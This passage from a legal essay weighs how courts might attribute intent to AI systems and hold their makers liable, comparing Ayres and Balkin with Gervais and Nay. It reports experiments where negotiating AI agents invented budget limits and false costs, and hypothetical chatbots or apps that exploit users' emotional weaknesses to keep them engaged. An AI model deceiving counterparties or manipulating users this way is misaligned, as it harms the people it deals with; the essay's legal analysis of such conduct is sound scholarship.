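Ayres and Balkin would make this focus on the people behind the technology a general rule. They think existing AI programs lack human-like intentions, and they compare a program to a legal agent, someone who acts on another's behalf, as an employee acts for an employer. They propose that courts should, where necessary, presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably.

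Ayres and Balkin would keep any higher standard the law already sets. For example, a financial adviser with a legal duty to put clients first could not reduce that duty by handing the work to software.

In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person accused of making threats online understood that his words would frighten people. Without this requirement, people might censor themselves for fear of prosecution. Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that this reason for considering a person's state of mind doesn't apply to a program, which has no political liberty to protect and doesn't hold back out of fear.

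Liability may lead developers to restrict what their AI systems say. A company liable for what its chatbot says about suicide or politics may train it to avoid those subjects, and some users would lose a source of help. A reasonableness standard would reduce this problem but not remove it. For false statements about people, Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable precautions, such as careful choice of training data, filters, testing, updates and warnings, but they would not expect a developer to prevent every error.

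Under their proposal, the gambler from the start of this section would have to show that a reasonable developer would have foreseen the risk and done more to prevent it, but he would not have to prove that anyone wanted him to bet. Making that case has become easier since Williams and colleagues published their experiments in 2024 and OpenAI described its own problems with user feedback in 2025.

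Presuming that a program intends every foreseeable effect attributes intent far more broadly than incentive-based accounts do. It would imply that a feed that foreseeably ruins its users' sleep intends to do so, even if their tiredness does not increase its reward. The difference hardly matters for compensation, because the users suffer the same harm either way. It matters more for a regulator deciding what a company has to change, because continued training may undo a fix if the harm increases the feed's reward.

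### Intent for particular legal purposes

Gervais and Nay criticise Ayres and Balkin for tying responsibility to humans on the ground that AI lacks mental states. But both positions allow courts to ascribe intent to AI systems, and both make people pay for the harm. They differ mainly over what legal intent is. Gervais and Nay argue that courts have always used it to decide when an agreement binds, who deserves blame and which risks need special care, and that it has never simply described anyone's inner states.

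Gervais and Nay include among their examples *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 case in which a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Gervais and Nay argue that if courts can find intent in a person's outward conduct, whatever he was privately thinking, courts can also treat some AI conduct as intentional without deciding whether the system has a mind or any rights.

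They propose five factors for deciding when to do so:

- how far the system chooses its own means, without instructions or human control
- whether it keeps pursuing an objective when it meets obstacles
- whether its design predictably leads people to trust or depend on it
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour
- whether it operates in a risky setting, such as health care, or with vulnerable users

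Conduct that counts as intentional in a claim for damages may not count as intentional in a criminal trial. Gervais and Nay reject the idea that a machine can be guilty, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish one. For the trading program, they would ask whether the people who released it knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of market manipulation. That would be recklessness, which is enough for some offences.

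They support the factors with two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build server software while the researchers' setup caused repeated failures. Over 50 trials, it sometimes gave up but never switched to a different objective. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated software licences 100 times. The agents were not told to mislead, but they invented budget limits and cited costs that did not appear in their objectives.

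Neither experiment tested what the agents would have done if the outcome had been guaranteed whatever they did, so both are weaker evidence of intent than the tests that Ward and colleagues proposed. The experiments are more useful for judging the people who deploy such agents, because a company that knows its negotiating agent may bluff can't easily claim to be surprised when it does. Under American agency law, the company is also generally liable for misrepresentations that an agent makes with apparent authority.

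The last three factors do not really concern whether a system aims at anything. A program that acted at random would be very hard to explain, but that would be a poor reason to call its behaviour intentional. Gervais and Nay defend counting difficulty of explanation because a company could otherwise escape liability by building something nobody understands. This is a good reason to shift the burden of proof, but using the factor to establish intent makes "intentional" a name for conduct that someone should be liable for. Incentive-based intent is narrower and gives a court something definite to investigate, namely what training rewarded.

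In their discussion of product liability, Gervais and Nay consider a company that programs a chatbot to maximise session time. If the chatbot succeeds by exploiting users' emotional weaknesses, they regard the harm as the design working as planned. That overstates the case, because the company planned for long sessions and may have hoped that people would stay because the conversation was good. The reward shows that the company wanted people to stay, but further evidence is needed to show that it foresaw or accepted how the chatbot would keep them.

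### Whether machine intent shields a system's makers

Critics worry that attributing intent to machines gives companies an excuse. If the meditation app intended to make people dependent, its makers could claim that their own product misled them. Employment law suggests a reply, because when an employee cheats a customer in the course of her work, her intent does not excuse her employer and may be the reason the employer is liable.

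Gervais and Nay see more danger in treating a system's behaviour as legally irrelevant, because everyone involved can then blame the system's autonomy. They would attribute the behaviour to a company and never hold the program responsible. They cite *Anderson v. TikTok*, in which an American appeal court treated TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous challenge as the platform's own expression. Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so it did not cover the claim.

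The comparison with employees is imperfect because employers are generally liable only for what employees do within the scope of their work. The meditation company could therefore argue that its app had acted against its wishes. The best reply is that the company chose the training objective. An employee may cheat for her own reasons, but on an incentive-based account, the app intends to make users dependent only if training rewarded it for doing so. To prove the app's intent, a claimant therefore needs evidence about a decision the company made.

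How much this evidence proves depends on what the objective rewards. The exercise company rewarded its app when users reported feeling guilty, so it could hardly deny that it wanted them to feel guilty. The meditation company rewarded completed sessions, which shows that it wanted sessions but not that it wanted dependence. The reward may still show that the company should have foreseen the risk of dependence. If the company then learned what the app was doing and left it running, the case for recklessness would be much stronger. A company that tests several versions and keeps the most used one has also made a choice, even if no engineer wrote a reward for dependence.

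The training objective sometimes reveals almost nothing. A developer that trained a model only to predict text did not reward it for influencing customers, so a court would have to look at the developer's choice of data and whether anyone tested the model. A shop that licenses a model did not choose its objective. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility according to what each party controlled. The shop controlled its instructions to the model, its safeguards and its decision to use the model with those customers.

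The worry about shielding is more serious in criminal law. A court can make a company pay for what its program did, but it generally can't send an executive to prison for an aim that only the program had. If judges began to attribute the guilty mind to the program, prosecutors might look less closely at what the executive knew. Gervais and Nay avoid this risk by refusing to recognise criminal intent in machines.

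Using training objectives as evidence could also give companies a reason to keep vague records of them. Gervais and Nay propose that regulators require logs and version histories, and that courts draw unfavourable conclusions when a company cannot reconstruct what its system did. Claims based on training incentives would depend heavily on such rules, since the company usually holds the only records of what it rewarded.
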